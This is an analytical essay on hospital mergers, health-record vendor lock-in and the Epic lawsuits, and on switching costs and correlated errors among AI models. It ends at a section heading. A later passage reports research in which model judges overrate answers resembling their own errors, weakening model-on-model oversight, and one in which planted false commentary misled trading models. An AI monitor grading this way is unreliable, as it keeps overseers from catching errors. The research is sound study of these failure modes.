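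The quality improvements are easier to believe for rural and poorly resourced hospitals. Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals*, compared 172 rural hospitals that merged with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell further at those that merged. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* describes a poorly resourced community hospital that an academic system absorbed completely. Its death rate fell by 0.71 percentage points, or 27%. This is a single case, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed. But the hospitals in both studies probably had more to gain from a capable owner than the 49 hospitals in the 2007 takeover.

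### What carries over to AI

Electronic records mostly didn't create a real cost gap between hospitals, so the lack of takeovers driven by differences in records is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did create one. Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals in the best locations saw savings only after about three years, so the small productivity gains from AI that Yotzov and colleagues found by early 2026 don't rule out larger ones later. But three years was also long enough for inexperienced hospitals to catch up with experienced ones. If firms learn to use AI at a similar pace, a buyer's advantage may be fading by the time the savings appear.

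AI differs from a hospital's record system because hospitals can rent it. In 2019, hospital leaders told the hospital association's consultants that smaller hospital systems would struggle to afford AI, because they lacked data and couldn't compete for specialists. One leader estimated that doubling a hospital system's revenue from $5 billion to $10 billion would cut its IT costs per patient by 30%. If IT made up 5% of the system's costs, its total costs per patient would fall by 1.5%. A small hospital can now rent a model that no hospital could have built in 2019, so it needs fewer AI specialists of its own, although it still has set-up costs.

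The finding that takeovers spread technology probably carries over best to AI. An owner can decide what technology its companies use, even if it bought them for other reasons. The accounting group Current already does this with its tax-return agent. The 2007 hospital merger suggests that standardising can be slow and incomplete, since two-fifths of the acquired hospitals were still not on the buyer's system when the rollout stopped.

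Whether prices rise depends more on which firms merge than on the technology they use. Hospitals are an extreme case because patients can't easily travel, and insurers find it hard to sell a plan that excludes the main local hospital. A business that is unhappy with its accountant can often hire one in another city. But AI roll-ups resemble hospitals' purchases of doctors' practices in that each deal may be too small for the parties to have to report it, so an authority might not notice that one owner had bought most of the practices in a town.

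The HITECH Act's payments and penalties also helped close the technology gap between hospitals. Average scores doubled in seven years, and a hospital that was behind in 2009 could catch up without being acquired. Most small businesses have no comparable incentive to adopt AI, so their gap could last longer. However, AI is much cheaper to start using than a hospital record system.

To test the cost-gap argument properly for AI, researchers would need scores like Lite's that show how deeply each firm used AI in the years before a takeover. The Census Bureau has made a start by asking firms how many of their business functions use AI. If researchers linked those answers to a list of takeovers that included small private firms, they could check whether firms that use AI heavily are buying firms that don't. They would need to compare buyers of similar size, or they might, like Lite, be unable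 to separate the effect of a buyer's technology from that of its size.

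## Vendor lock-in in health records and in AI

About 8% of US hospitals changed their EHR vendor in an average year between 2005 and 2019, and 49% did so at least once in that period, according to *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024). Hospitals are therefore rarely locked in completely, but another vendor has to be much better, not just slightly better, before switching is worth the cost.

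That cost can be high. The Mayo Clinic reportedly spent more than $1.5 billion on its move to Epic. St. Peter's Health in Montana, which has about 120 beds, spent $25 million, or roughly $208,000 a bed. If a hospital of that size expected a new system to be worth $2 million a year more than its old one and to last ten years, the $20 million gain would not cover the $25 million cost of switching, so the hospital would keep the system it considers worse.

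### Why health records are hard to replace

A hospital that changes vendors has to move its old records. Two vendors may store an allergy or a dose differently, so someone has to decide how to transfer each item and check the result. Parrish (2025), in *Interoperability of Electronic Medical Records*, highlights this problem in a case study of a hypothetical hospital that replaces an in-house system with a commercial one.

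Staff also have to learn the new system. Research on EHR adoption typically finds that productivity dips at first, and hospitals often need several years to finish a rollout. Vendors tailor their software to each hospital, so replacing it can mean rebuilding order forms, alerts and billing rules that staff have refined over years.

These costs help every vendor keep its existing customers to some extent, but hospitals' need to exchange records with their neighbours mainly helps vendors that are already large. In a 2022 survey cited by Dix and colleagues, 38% of primary care doctors found it very easy to use information from organisations with the same EHR vendor, and only 8% from organisations with a different one. Switching costs are similar in both directions, but a hospital gains easier exchange when it leaves a small vendor for the one its neighbours use, and loses it when it moves the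 other way.

Hospitals' choices fit this explanation. Among those that switched once, 39% moved to the most common vendor in their local market and 9% moved away from it, according to a June 2026 presentation of the same study, *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2026). Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 69% moved to the system's most common vendor. These figures don't prove that hospitals were following their neighbours, because the most common vendor may just have the best software.

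### Who switched in 2025

Epic's health records software covered less than 5% of US hospital beds in 2005 and 56.9% in 2025. Its share of hospitals is lower, at 43.7%, because its customers tend to be large. The 2025 figures come from KLAS Research, which surveys hospitals about their software, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*.

| Vendor | Share of acute care hospitals, 2025 | Hospitals gained or lost in 2025 |
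|---|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% | +77 |
| Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) | 21.9% | −56 |
| Meditech | 14.7% | −7 |
| TruBridge | 7.6% | +2 |

With these shares, the market's HHI is about 2,700, between the values for three and four vendors of equal size.

Epic lost only one customer in 2025, but that could reflect satisfaction rather than lock-in. Buyers told KLAS that they chose Epic for its platform, its partnership and easy data exchange with regional partners. Oracle's customers provide better evidence of lock-in. In KLAS's sample, 30% said Oracle was not part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". Yet Oracle's share of hospitals fell by only one percentage point that year. KLAS didn't separate the hospitals that might leave from those that felt stuck, so the number of locked-in customers is unclear.

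Some Oracle customers are also waiting to see its new AI-enabled EHR. *US Acute Care EHR Market Share 2026* (Tate and Warburton, 2026), the KLAS report itself, found that EHR purchase decisions affected 40% fewer hospitals in 2025 than in 2024. It attributes the drop partly to uncertainty about government policy and partly to hospitals spending the money on AI and other tools that pay off sooner. AI may therefore already be prolonging hospitals' dependence on their record vendors by competing for the same budget.

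Most of Epic's new hospitals (49 of 77) were midsize standalone hospitals or belonged to small systems. Another seven small hospitals chose Community Connect, which lets a small hospital use Epic through a larger system that already has it, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. The small hospital avoids the cost of a separate installation and gets the larger system's technology without selling itself, but it comes to depend on both the vendor and the larger system.

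### Acquired hospitals often kept their old vendor

Many hospitals don't move to their new owner's main records vendor after an acquisition, even though the owner can order the switch. Holmgren and Adler-Milstein examined 88 hospitals acquired between 2012 and 2014, using survey data up to 2016. According to Healthcare Dive, 18 of them already used the buyer's main vendor, 31 switched to it, and 39 stayed on a different one. Of the 70 hospitals that could have switched, 44% did.

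Some of the 39 probably switched later. Only six hospitals changed vendors in the year of the deal and 13 took two years, so a hospital acquired in 2014 barely had time to switch before the data ended. In the large merger that Gaynor and colleagues studied, the rollout of the buyer's system lasted five years.

About three-quarters of the hospitals that switched chose Epic or Cerner, so mergers helped concentrate the vendor market, but they were probably not the main cause. If 35% of the 866 takeovers in Lite's data had led to a switch, that would be about 300 switches in six or seven years. At the usual rate of 8% a year, nearly 400 of the 4,720 hospitals in Holmgren and Adler-Milstein's data would have changed vendors every year. On this rough estimate, only around one switch in ten followed a takeover. Epic became dominant mostly because hospitals chose it without a new owner telling them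 to. This weakens the link between the second and third claims in the argument about AI, because an industry can standardise on a few suppliers with hardly any mergers.

### What two hospitals gain from sharing a vendor

Hospitals send each other patients by transferring people who are already admitted or by referring them for a test or a specialist's opinion. Dix and colleagues used Medicare claims up to 2017 to follow these patients between pairs of hospitals. Some pairs started with different vendors and later came to share one. The study compares them, before and after, with pairs that never shared a vendor, by estimating

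outcome = β × shared vendor + pair effect + year effect + controls + error.

As in Lite's regression, the two effects remove permanent differences and national trends, so β is the change that came with sharing a vendor.

Once two hospitals shared a vendor, the number of patients one transferred to the other rose by 8%, from an average of 4.9 a year to about 5.3. Referrals rose by about 10%. Hospitals that switched vendors did not transfer more patients overall, so the extra patients would otherwise have gone to a different hospital.

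The receiving hospital also charged about $2,800 (3.7%) less for a transferred patient and took 2.1% fewer scans, probably because its doctors could see the first hospital's scans. Referred patients had 2.8% fewer tests. They were also 11% less likely to be admitted to another hospital within 60 days, which suggests better care. Transferred patients, who are usually sicker, had no similar drop in readmissions.

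The 11% fall is small in absolute terms: the 2026 presentation reports a drop of 0.33 percentage points, from a rate of 3.9% at these pairs before they shared a vendor. That is a fall of about 8%, so the 11% is presumably relative to a lower average for the whole sample. Even a change of 0.33 points would matter across millions of referrals a year.

A hospital that installs a new EHR may improve for reasons other than sharing a vendor, such as better software or new managers. To check this, Dix and colleagues looked at switches that did not give a pair of hospitals the same vendor, and found no change in the number of patients the pair shared. The evidence on health is somewhat weaker, because tests and readmissions among referred patients had already declined slightly a few years before the switch.

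The saving on transferred patients was largest when the two hospitals had different owners. Hospitals can therefore get this benefit without merging, which weakens hospital groups' defense of mergers as a way to connect records.

Sharing a vendor can also send patients to worse providers. When a hospital switched vendors, its patients did better if better local hospitals used the new vendor, and worse if worse hospitals used it. Xue and Meyerhoefer (2025), in *The Effects of Switching Electronic Health Record Developer on Specialty Referrals*, reach a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. If family doctors prefer convenient referrals, fewer patients may reach the best specialists, and the market may drift towards a single vendor.

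### If every hospital used Epic

The strongest argument for a single vendor comes from a simulation by Dix and colleagues. They first estimated how easily hospitals exchange records, on a scale from 0 to 1, from hospitals' reports of whether they can add outside data to their records without retyping it. Exchange between two Epic hospitals scored 0.62 to 0.85, depending on the year, the highest among the major vendors. They then used past transfers to estimate how much farther hospitals and patients would go for easier exchange, which let them express a gain in interoperability as an equivalent reduction in travel.

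| Scenario | Gain per transferred patient | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect exchange between all hospitals | 56.5 km | 100% |
| Every hospital uses Epic | 34.4 km | 61% |
| Perfect exchange within each vendor only | 19.1 km | 34% |
| A minimum standard for all exchange | 19.1 km | 34% |

An all-Epic market would capture most of the possible gain because every exchange would be as easy as Epic-to-Epic exchange is now. Perfecting exchange only within each vendor would do much less, partly because it would give hospitals more reason to choose partners based on their software. The minimum standard in the last row would bring every exchange up to at least 0.51, the 2019 average. It would achieve more than half the gain of an all-Epic market while leaving the competing vendors in place.

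The simulation omits what Epic would charge. A hospital with no other vendor to turn to can't threaten to leave, so prices could rise enough to cancel out the benefit. Epic would also have less reason to improve its software. The simulation assumes the software would stay as good as it was, but Epic built it while it had competitors.

The simulation also doesn't subtract the cost of switching the hospitals that don't use Epic. They make up more than half of US hospitals, and the St. Peter's figure suggests that even a small one might pay tens of millions of dollars. The 61% includes convenience for the hospital that sends the patient as well as benefits to the patient, and the model can't separate the two. The data cover transfers of patients in traditional Medicare up to 2019, but by 2023 more than half of the people eligible for Medicare had chosen privately run plans. The model also leaves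 out outages and software faults, which would reach every hospital at once in a market with one vendor.

Between 2013 and 2019, hospitals achieved about a third of the gain that perfect exchange of health records would have brought, according to the 2026 presentation. Better technology accounts for 70% of that progress and hospitals' choice of vendor for 30%.

Most of the benefit went to hospitals that switched to Epic where it was already common. The presentation's estimates imply that if half of a market used Epic in 2013 and that share then stayed the same, a hospital that switched gained the equivalent of 19 km more than a neighbour that didn't. If nobody else used Epic, it gained only about 2 km more. In the market where half used Epic, the hospital also received about 15% more transfers than it would have without switching, and transfers bring revenue. This explains why a hospital might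 pay to join the leading vendor even if it thought another vendor's software was just as good.

### Information blocking and the suits against Epic

A vendor that benefits when its own customers can easily exchange records has little incentive to make exchange with other vendors equally easy. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned "information blocking", meaning practices that obstruct the exchange of electronic health records. Federal agencies established ways of enforcing the ban only in 2020 and 2024. In 2022, after the rules had become enforceable, 32% of hospitals still reported that a vendor, a healthcare provider or someone else had deliberately obstructed an exchange. Enforcement was infrequent as of late 2024, according to Dix and colleagues.

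The government has also set up a voluntary national exchange network, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which approved its first members in December 2023. TEFCA resembles the minimum standard in the simulation, but the simulation assumes that every hospital meets it, which a voluntary network can't guarantee.

Three plaintiffs have sued Epic. Particle Health, a start-up that helps organisations retrieve medical records, sued in September 2024, alleging that Epic cut off record access for dozens of Particle's customers, delayed approvals for new ones and publicly portrayed Particle as a privacy risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. Epic called the claims baseless. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let the monopolisation claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will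 Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports. The ruling means only that the allegations, if proven, would be enough to support those claims.

The parties then argued over how to define the market. Epic wanted an early ruling on this, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*, and Particle complained that Epic was withholding evidence Particle needed to respond. The market definition can decide a monopoly case because US courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market. Epic's share is below half when measured by hospitals but above half when measured by beds.

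CureIS Healthcare, another health technology company, sued Epic in May 2025, accusing it of disparaging CureIS's products to customers and misappropriating trade secrets, according to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network. Keeler (2025), who writes about health data, reports that the exchange of evidence was deadlocked in both this case and Particle's by late December 2025.

Texas, which sued Epic in December 2025, makes the broadest argument about lock-in. It alleges that Epic uses its control of records to suppress competition and raises costs by locking hospitals and software developers out of alternatives. The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending. Texas wants penalties, damages and structural remedies to restore competition, according to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*. Texas also points out that Epic's systems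 hold records on more than 325 million patients, about 90% of the population. That figure overstates Epic's hold on hospitals, since a patient probably needs only one visit to an Epic clinic to be counted.

Epic replies that its customers exchange more than 725 million records a month, over half of them with non-Epic systems, according to PYMNTS. If that is accurate, Epic isn't completely blocking its customers from sharing records with other systems. But the number of exchanges is weak evidence that doctors can easily use the records they receive, and records are easier to use when both systems come from the same vendor.

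Privacy can be a genuine reason to restrict access. Epic accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. It later dropped its claims against SelfRx, which said it did not know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). A vendor that opened its systems to everyone would make such misuse easier. But a vendor could also cite this risk to keep out a competitor, which makes these disputes difficult for courts.

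### Why AI models are easier to leave

Falling prices suggest that AI suppliers haven't locked in their customers yet. The OECD index of quality-adjusted language model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, halving roughly every year. Prices fell sharply for all uses, including coding and agents. A supplier whose customers couldn't leave would have little reason to cut prices so fast. However, suppliers may also charge little while they are signing up customers and raise prices once leaving has become expensive.

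Firms can also use several models at once. A hospital can't easily run two EHRs side by side because it needs one authoritative record for each patient. But a law firm can have one model review contracts and another draft emails, and shift work between them gradually. It had 453 language models to choose from in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024. A firm that already uses two suppliers has done much of the testing it would need to drop one, though a small firm may not want to pay for testing and securing both.

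So far, hospitals also gain no compatibility benefit from using the same language model as their neighbours, since they can read a discharge summary whichever model drafted it. This could change if agents from one supplier work better with each other than with agents from another.

### What could tie firms to an AI supplier

A firm that uses a chatbot for occasional questions can switch to another in an afternoon. An agent that processes invoices needs access to the accounting system, instructions tailored to how one model responds, and a history of past corrections. Replacing it raises the same problems hospitals face with records, on a smaller scale. The firm can copy its instructions, but another model may respond to them differently, so someone has to test everything again. Context stored in the supplier's own product may be harder to move.

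Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on one supplier's model, and an equally good model costs 20% less. The firm has 200 automated tasks, and re-testing each one takes two days at $600 a day, for a total of $240,000. Switching saves $200,000 a year, so it pays for itself in about 14 months. If both suppliers then cut their prices by 80%, switching saves only $40,000 a year and takes six years to pay for itself. Cheaper AI can therefore make firms less likely to switch suppliers.

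In that situation, staying does little financial harm, because the firm overpays by only $40,000. Lock-in is more worrying if the firm wants to leave because the model makes dangerous mistakes. Switching still costs $240,000, with no savings on the bill to offset it. Heavier use of agents would also raise the bill again, but AI may become good at rewriting connections and running tests, which would make leaving cheaper.

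The OECD brief warns that as AI agents reach deeper into firms' IT systems, security concerns could raise switching costs and push customers towards bundles from large, integrated technology companies. It also notes that companies active in several layers of the market can build AI into products their customers already use, which can weaken competition even as model prices fall.

### AI note-taking in Epic hospitals

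Hospitals already buy AI this way. Ambient note-taking tools listen to doctor-patient conversations and draft clinical notes, which the doctor checks. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, estimated how many Epic hospitals had adopted one of these tools by June 2025. The researchers started with the 12 tools listed under ambient voice recognition in Epic Showroom, Epic's marketplace for other companies' software. Epic then let them see which health systems had installed or were installing any of the 12.

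Of 2,784 hospitals that used Epic, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted at least one tool. This share is probably somewhat too high, because the study counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter even if only some used the tool. Adoption was more even than the cost-gap argument might suggest. After adjusting for other differences, it was 67.6% among hospitals with the highest operating margins and 58.0% among those with the lowest.

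In a market only a few years old, three tools (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations. Even if the three had equal shares, the HHI would be above 2,100, not far below that of the health record vendors.

The note-taking tool itself should be fairly easy to replace. It takes in speech and produces text, and a hospital could try a second tool in one department before moving the rest. Doctors would have to get used to a different style of note, and the hospital would have to repeat its checks on the new tool, but it wouldn't have to move decades of patient records.

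The dependence on Epic is harder to escape. A hospital can choose among 12 tools, but all of them have to work with its EHR. It can change its note-taking tool and keep Epic, but if it leaves Epic, it may have to reconnect or replace that tool and every other AI product it has added. Each product is easy to add but makes changing the EHR slightly harder. A vendor that runs the marketplace could also give its own AI better access to the record than competing products get, which may matter more to hospitals than differences between the underlying models.

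Counting AI developers could therefore make hospitals look freer than they are. The Emory study doesn't show that Epic has restricted any tool, and its data cover neither tools bought outside the marketplace nor hospitals with other EHRs.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the supplier the least control. The developer can't switch off a copy that a firm already has or raise its price, and the firm can change hosting companies without changing the model. The OECD brief says that open-source development lowers entry costs and reduces dependence on a few providers, but that open models can also create ecosystems that benefit a few companies.

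Firms can still become tied to the model itself. A firm that has trained a model on its own files and built products on it would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another, even though the original developer has no control over the firm.

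## Shared models and correlated errors

Ten hospitals that share an AI model won't necessarily have more failures than ten hospitals with different models, but their failures will tend to happen together. Suppose each of n users has a probability p of failing in a given month, and r is the correlation between any two users' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both fail or neither does). The expected number of failures is np, whatever the correlation. Correlation only affects the variance, which measures how widely the number of failures swings around that average:

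variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

Here are the results for ten users:

| | Separate models, 5% risk | Shared model, 5% risk | Shared model, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.475 | 4.75 | 1.96 |
| Chance that at least one user fails | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |

The last column matters most in practice, since users often share a model because it is better. Average failures are 60% lower than with separate models, but the chance that everyone fails at once rises from almost zero to 1 in 50.

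That is a good trade if the harm from each failure adds up independently. Ten accounting firms that misfile a return in the same month cause about as much damage as they would in different months. It can be a bad trade if the users are each other's backup. A hospital whose system fails can send patients to the hospital next door, unless that hospital's system has failed too. If a single failure costs $1 million, failures of separate models cost $500,000 a month on average. The better shared model costs less than that only if the failure of all ten hospitals together costs under $25 million (2% × $25 million = $500,000), which is two and a half times the cost of ten separate failures.

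Most real cases lie between the extremes, where the pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how likely it is that all users fail together. For example, ten users might each have a 5% risk of failure, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two users' failures. If a common fault occasionally hits all ten and their failures are otherwise independent, all ten fail about 1.6% of the time. If conditions instead raise and lower everyone's risk together by varying amounts, the figure is about 0.08% under one standard model (a beta distribution). Most tests of AI models report only pairwise figures.

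### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

In the table, a more accurate shared model always reduces average failures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this need not hold when the users compete with each other. Their model works as follows:

1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither can observe how good the candidates really are.
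2. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent errors, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.
3. Chance decides which firm hires first. It takes the top candidate on its list, and the other firm takes the best remaining candidate on its own list.

The result needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a committee with two posts to fill hires its favourite, and would then do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up. Second, a firm hiring after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is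 then more likely to have missed the best candidate.

Now suppose the algorithm is just as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm should use its own evaluator, because an independent ranking is worth more to it than a shared one whose top candidate may already be taken. As the algorithm improves, this advantage shrinks, until at some level of accuracy the firm does equally well either way. But a firm with a human evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, because the rival would be a weaker competitor. So at this level of accuracy, both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm.

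If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm prefers it regardless of what the other does, and both end up with worse hires than before the algorithm existed. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

The loss tends to be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing has no effect under one common model of ranking errors, and everyone gains when the algorithm is much more accurate. The paradox is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a firm can't measure the effect on the whole market with its own accuracy tests.

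### A market with many firms

With many firms, the difference can be larger. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, give each applicant a true value v and let firms see only v plus a random error X. Under monoculture, all firms see the same error. Under polyculture, where firms evaluate applicants independently, each firm sees a different one. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level where all jobs are filled. An applicant then gets a job if

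monoculture: v + X > cutoff
polyculture: v + (the largest of the m firms' errors) > a higher cutoff.

With many firms, almost every applicant is overrated by at least one, and their highest scores are too high by about the same amount. Ranking applicants by their highest score therefore puts them nearly in order of true value. Together the firms hire almost exactly the right people, although none of them judges applicants well. Under monoculture, adding more firms does not remove the shared error.

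In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs. Their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Under monoculture the cutoff is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of getting a job equals their true value. Someone with a value of 0.9 has a 10% chance of not being hired, and someone with a value of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being hired. With a very large number of independent firms, the stronger applicant is almost certain to get a job and the weaker one is almost certain not to. The average value of those hired would be 0.75, compared with 0.67 under monoculture.

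Applicants as a group do better under monoculture. Five hundred people miss out either way, but under monoculture anyone who clears the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Sending more applications helps only under polyculture, which favours people who can apply widely.

The case for polyculture relies on errors being independent and rarely extreme. If very large errors are common enough, the best score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes nearly random.

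### Objections to the case against monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the main arguments against monoculture, mostly as they apply to hiring.

A person rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because firms have jobs to fill. The runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left when the next firm hires. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people are left without a job. The best-known argument against sharing an algorithm, that a person it rejects has nowhere else to go, assumes that rejection by one firm means rejection by all.

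Critics also worry that a biased algorithm could exclude a whole social group, whereas ninety different algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan accept the point about bias but reply that people can miss out under polyculture without ranking badly anywhere. A candidate whom every firm ranks second may get no job if each firm has a different favourite. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but polyculture can be riskier if none is. This reply leaves out a likelier problem. Different suppliers' models may have the same bias, in which case using ninety of them would offer little protection.

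Another argument against a shared algorithm is that it might reject the same people year after year. That would happen if the algorithm never changed its rankings, but a reasonable one would account for new qualifications and recent work. An accurate polyculture might also pick the same people every year. A single algorithm gives applicants a single target for manipulation, but under polyculture an applicant can still concentrate on gaming one firm's test.

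Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They agree that many independent algorithms beat one algorithm of the same quality, but give three reasons why this may matter less in practice:

- Real evaluators, human or AI, don't make independent errors.
- Firms can choose independent sources of information if these give them an advantage. Under one set of assumptions, this guarantees that the hires are worth at least half as much as the best possible ones.
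- A single algorithm can combine the information from many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did slightly better than the firms did separately, and both beat an ordinary shared algorithm.

The guarantee of one half is not very reassuring, since it would permit a very large loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models.

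Hedden and Raghavan find the argument about exploration most compelling. If all recruiters rely on the same estimates, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never get another chance. In their simulations, separate algorithms identified the best option more often than a shared one. Online platforms reduce this problem by trying out options that look slightly worse.

These replies are fairly convincing for hiring, but several depend on firms competing for people and filling a fixed number of places. In medical diagnosis, by contrast, if a shared model misses a tumour in one patient, no other patient receives a correct diagnosis as a result, and no competitor has a reason to look for the patients the model missed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that medicine and criminal justice have a different structure and leave them to future work.

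Combining many models into one also has a safety drawback. If every clinic uses the average of ten models, nobody has a separate model whose disagreement might reveal that the average is wrong. And averaging works well only if the ten models make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer, so that two models wouldn't be treated as similar just because both are usually right.

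| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, predicted agreement rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company adds seven points and a shared architecture eight, compared with five for the same increase in accuracy. A buyer therefore can't predict how often two models will agree from the supplier or the models' accuracy alone.

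Public information did not explain some of the similarities between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Part of the agreement may have innocent causes. Some wrong answers are close to right, so any competent model might choose them. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake. The 60% measures how similar two models' errors are when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not the r in the variance formula.

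Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions and adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on ten-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that only slightly prefer different answers don't count as disagreeing completely.

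Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Both studies are from 2025, and today's models get many more of these questions right. The trend suggests that their remaining mistakes overlap even more, but neither study tested this. Everyday work is also mostly writing and multi-step tasks, where two models can go wrong in many more ways than on a multiple-choice test.

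### Models that favour answers like their own

Shared mistakes can also distort evaluations when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to questions drawn from a pool of 8,707. The judges had no answer key, and they gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (adjusted correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

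Kim and colleagues found the same bias on Helm and traced it to the judges' own errors. If a judge would answer a question incorrectly, it marks the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. Judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes reject. This limits how far organisations can rely on one model to check another.

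Differences between models can also be useful in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved most on tasks where the weaker and stronger models had made different mistakes.

### A simulated job market

To test some of the theory about hiring, Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable.

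When the researchers matched applicants to a fixed number of jobs, most of Peng and Garg's predictions held. Among the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model gave firms the worst hires but applicants the jobs they liked best. Firms did best when they used recent models from five different companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. Choosing a weaker model for variety can therefore leave firms worse off.

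### Shared behaviour in financial markets

More capable models also behave more alike in a simulated trading task. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven language models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, since that part pushes the price toward that value. They then compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated in more capable pairs, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

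The 21 pairs provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. With so few models, the test could also easily have missed a moderate effect of sharing a provider.

Correlation limits how much mixing models can help. If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour and ρ the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across N models is

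(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

This is the averaged form of the formula from the start of the section. Adding models reduces the first term but not the second. In the experiment, one model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of models could bring the average below 0.010. Using two models instead of one gives half of the possible reduction, and using eight gives seven-eighths.

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had good information, their similar behaviour did no harm, and prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced the random traders. The researchers then gave every model a stream of commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, prices strayed five to seven times further from the true value than in the baseline.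 One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

This experiment shows the danger of shared misinformation more clearly than the danger of shared models. Every agent received the same false claims, and each simulated market used only one family of language models. Mixing models from different suppliers might not have helped, since the commentary misled all three models tested.

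### Three suppliers with the same favourite

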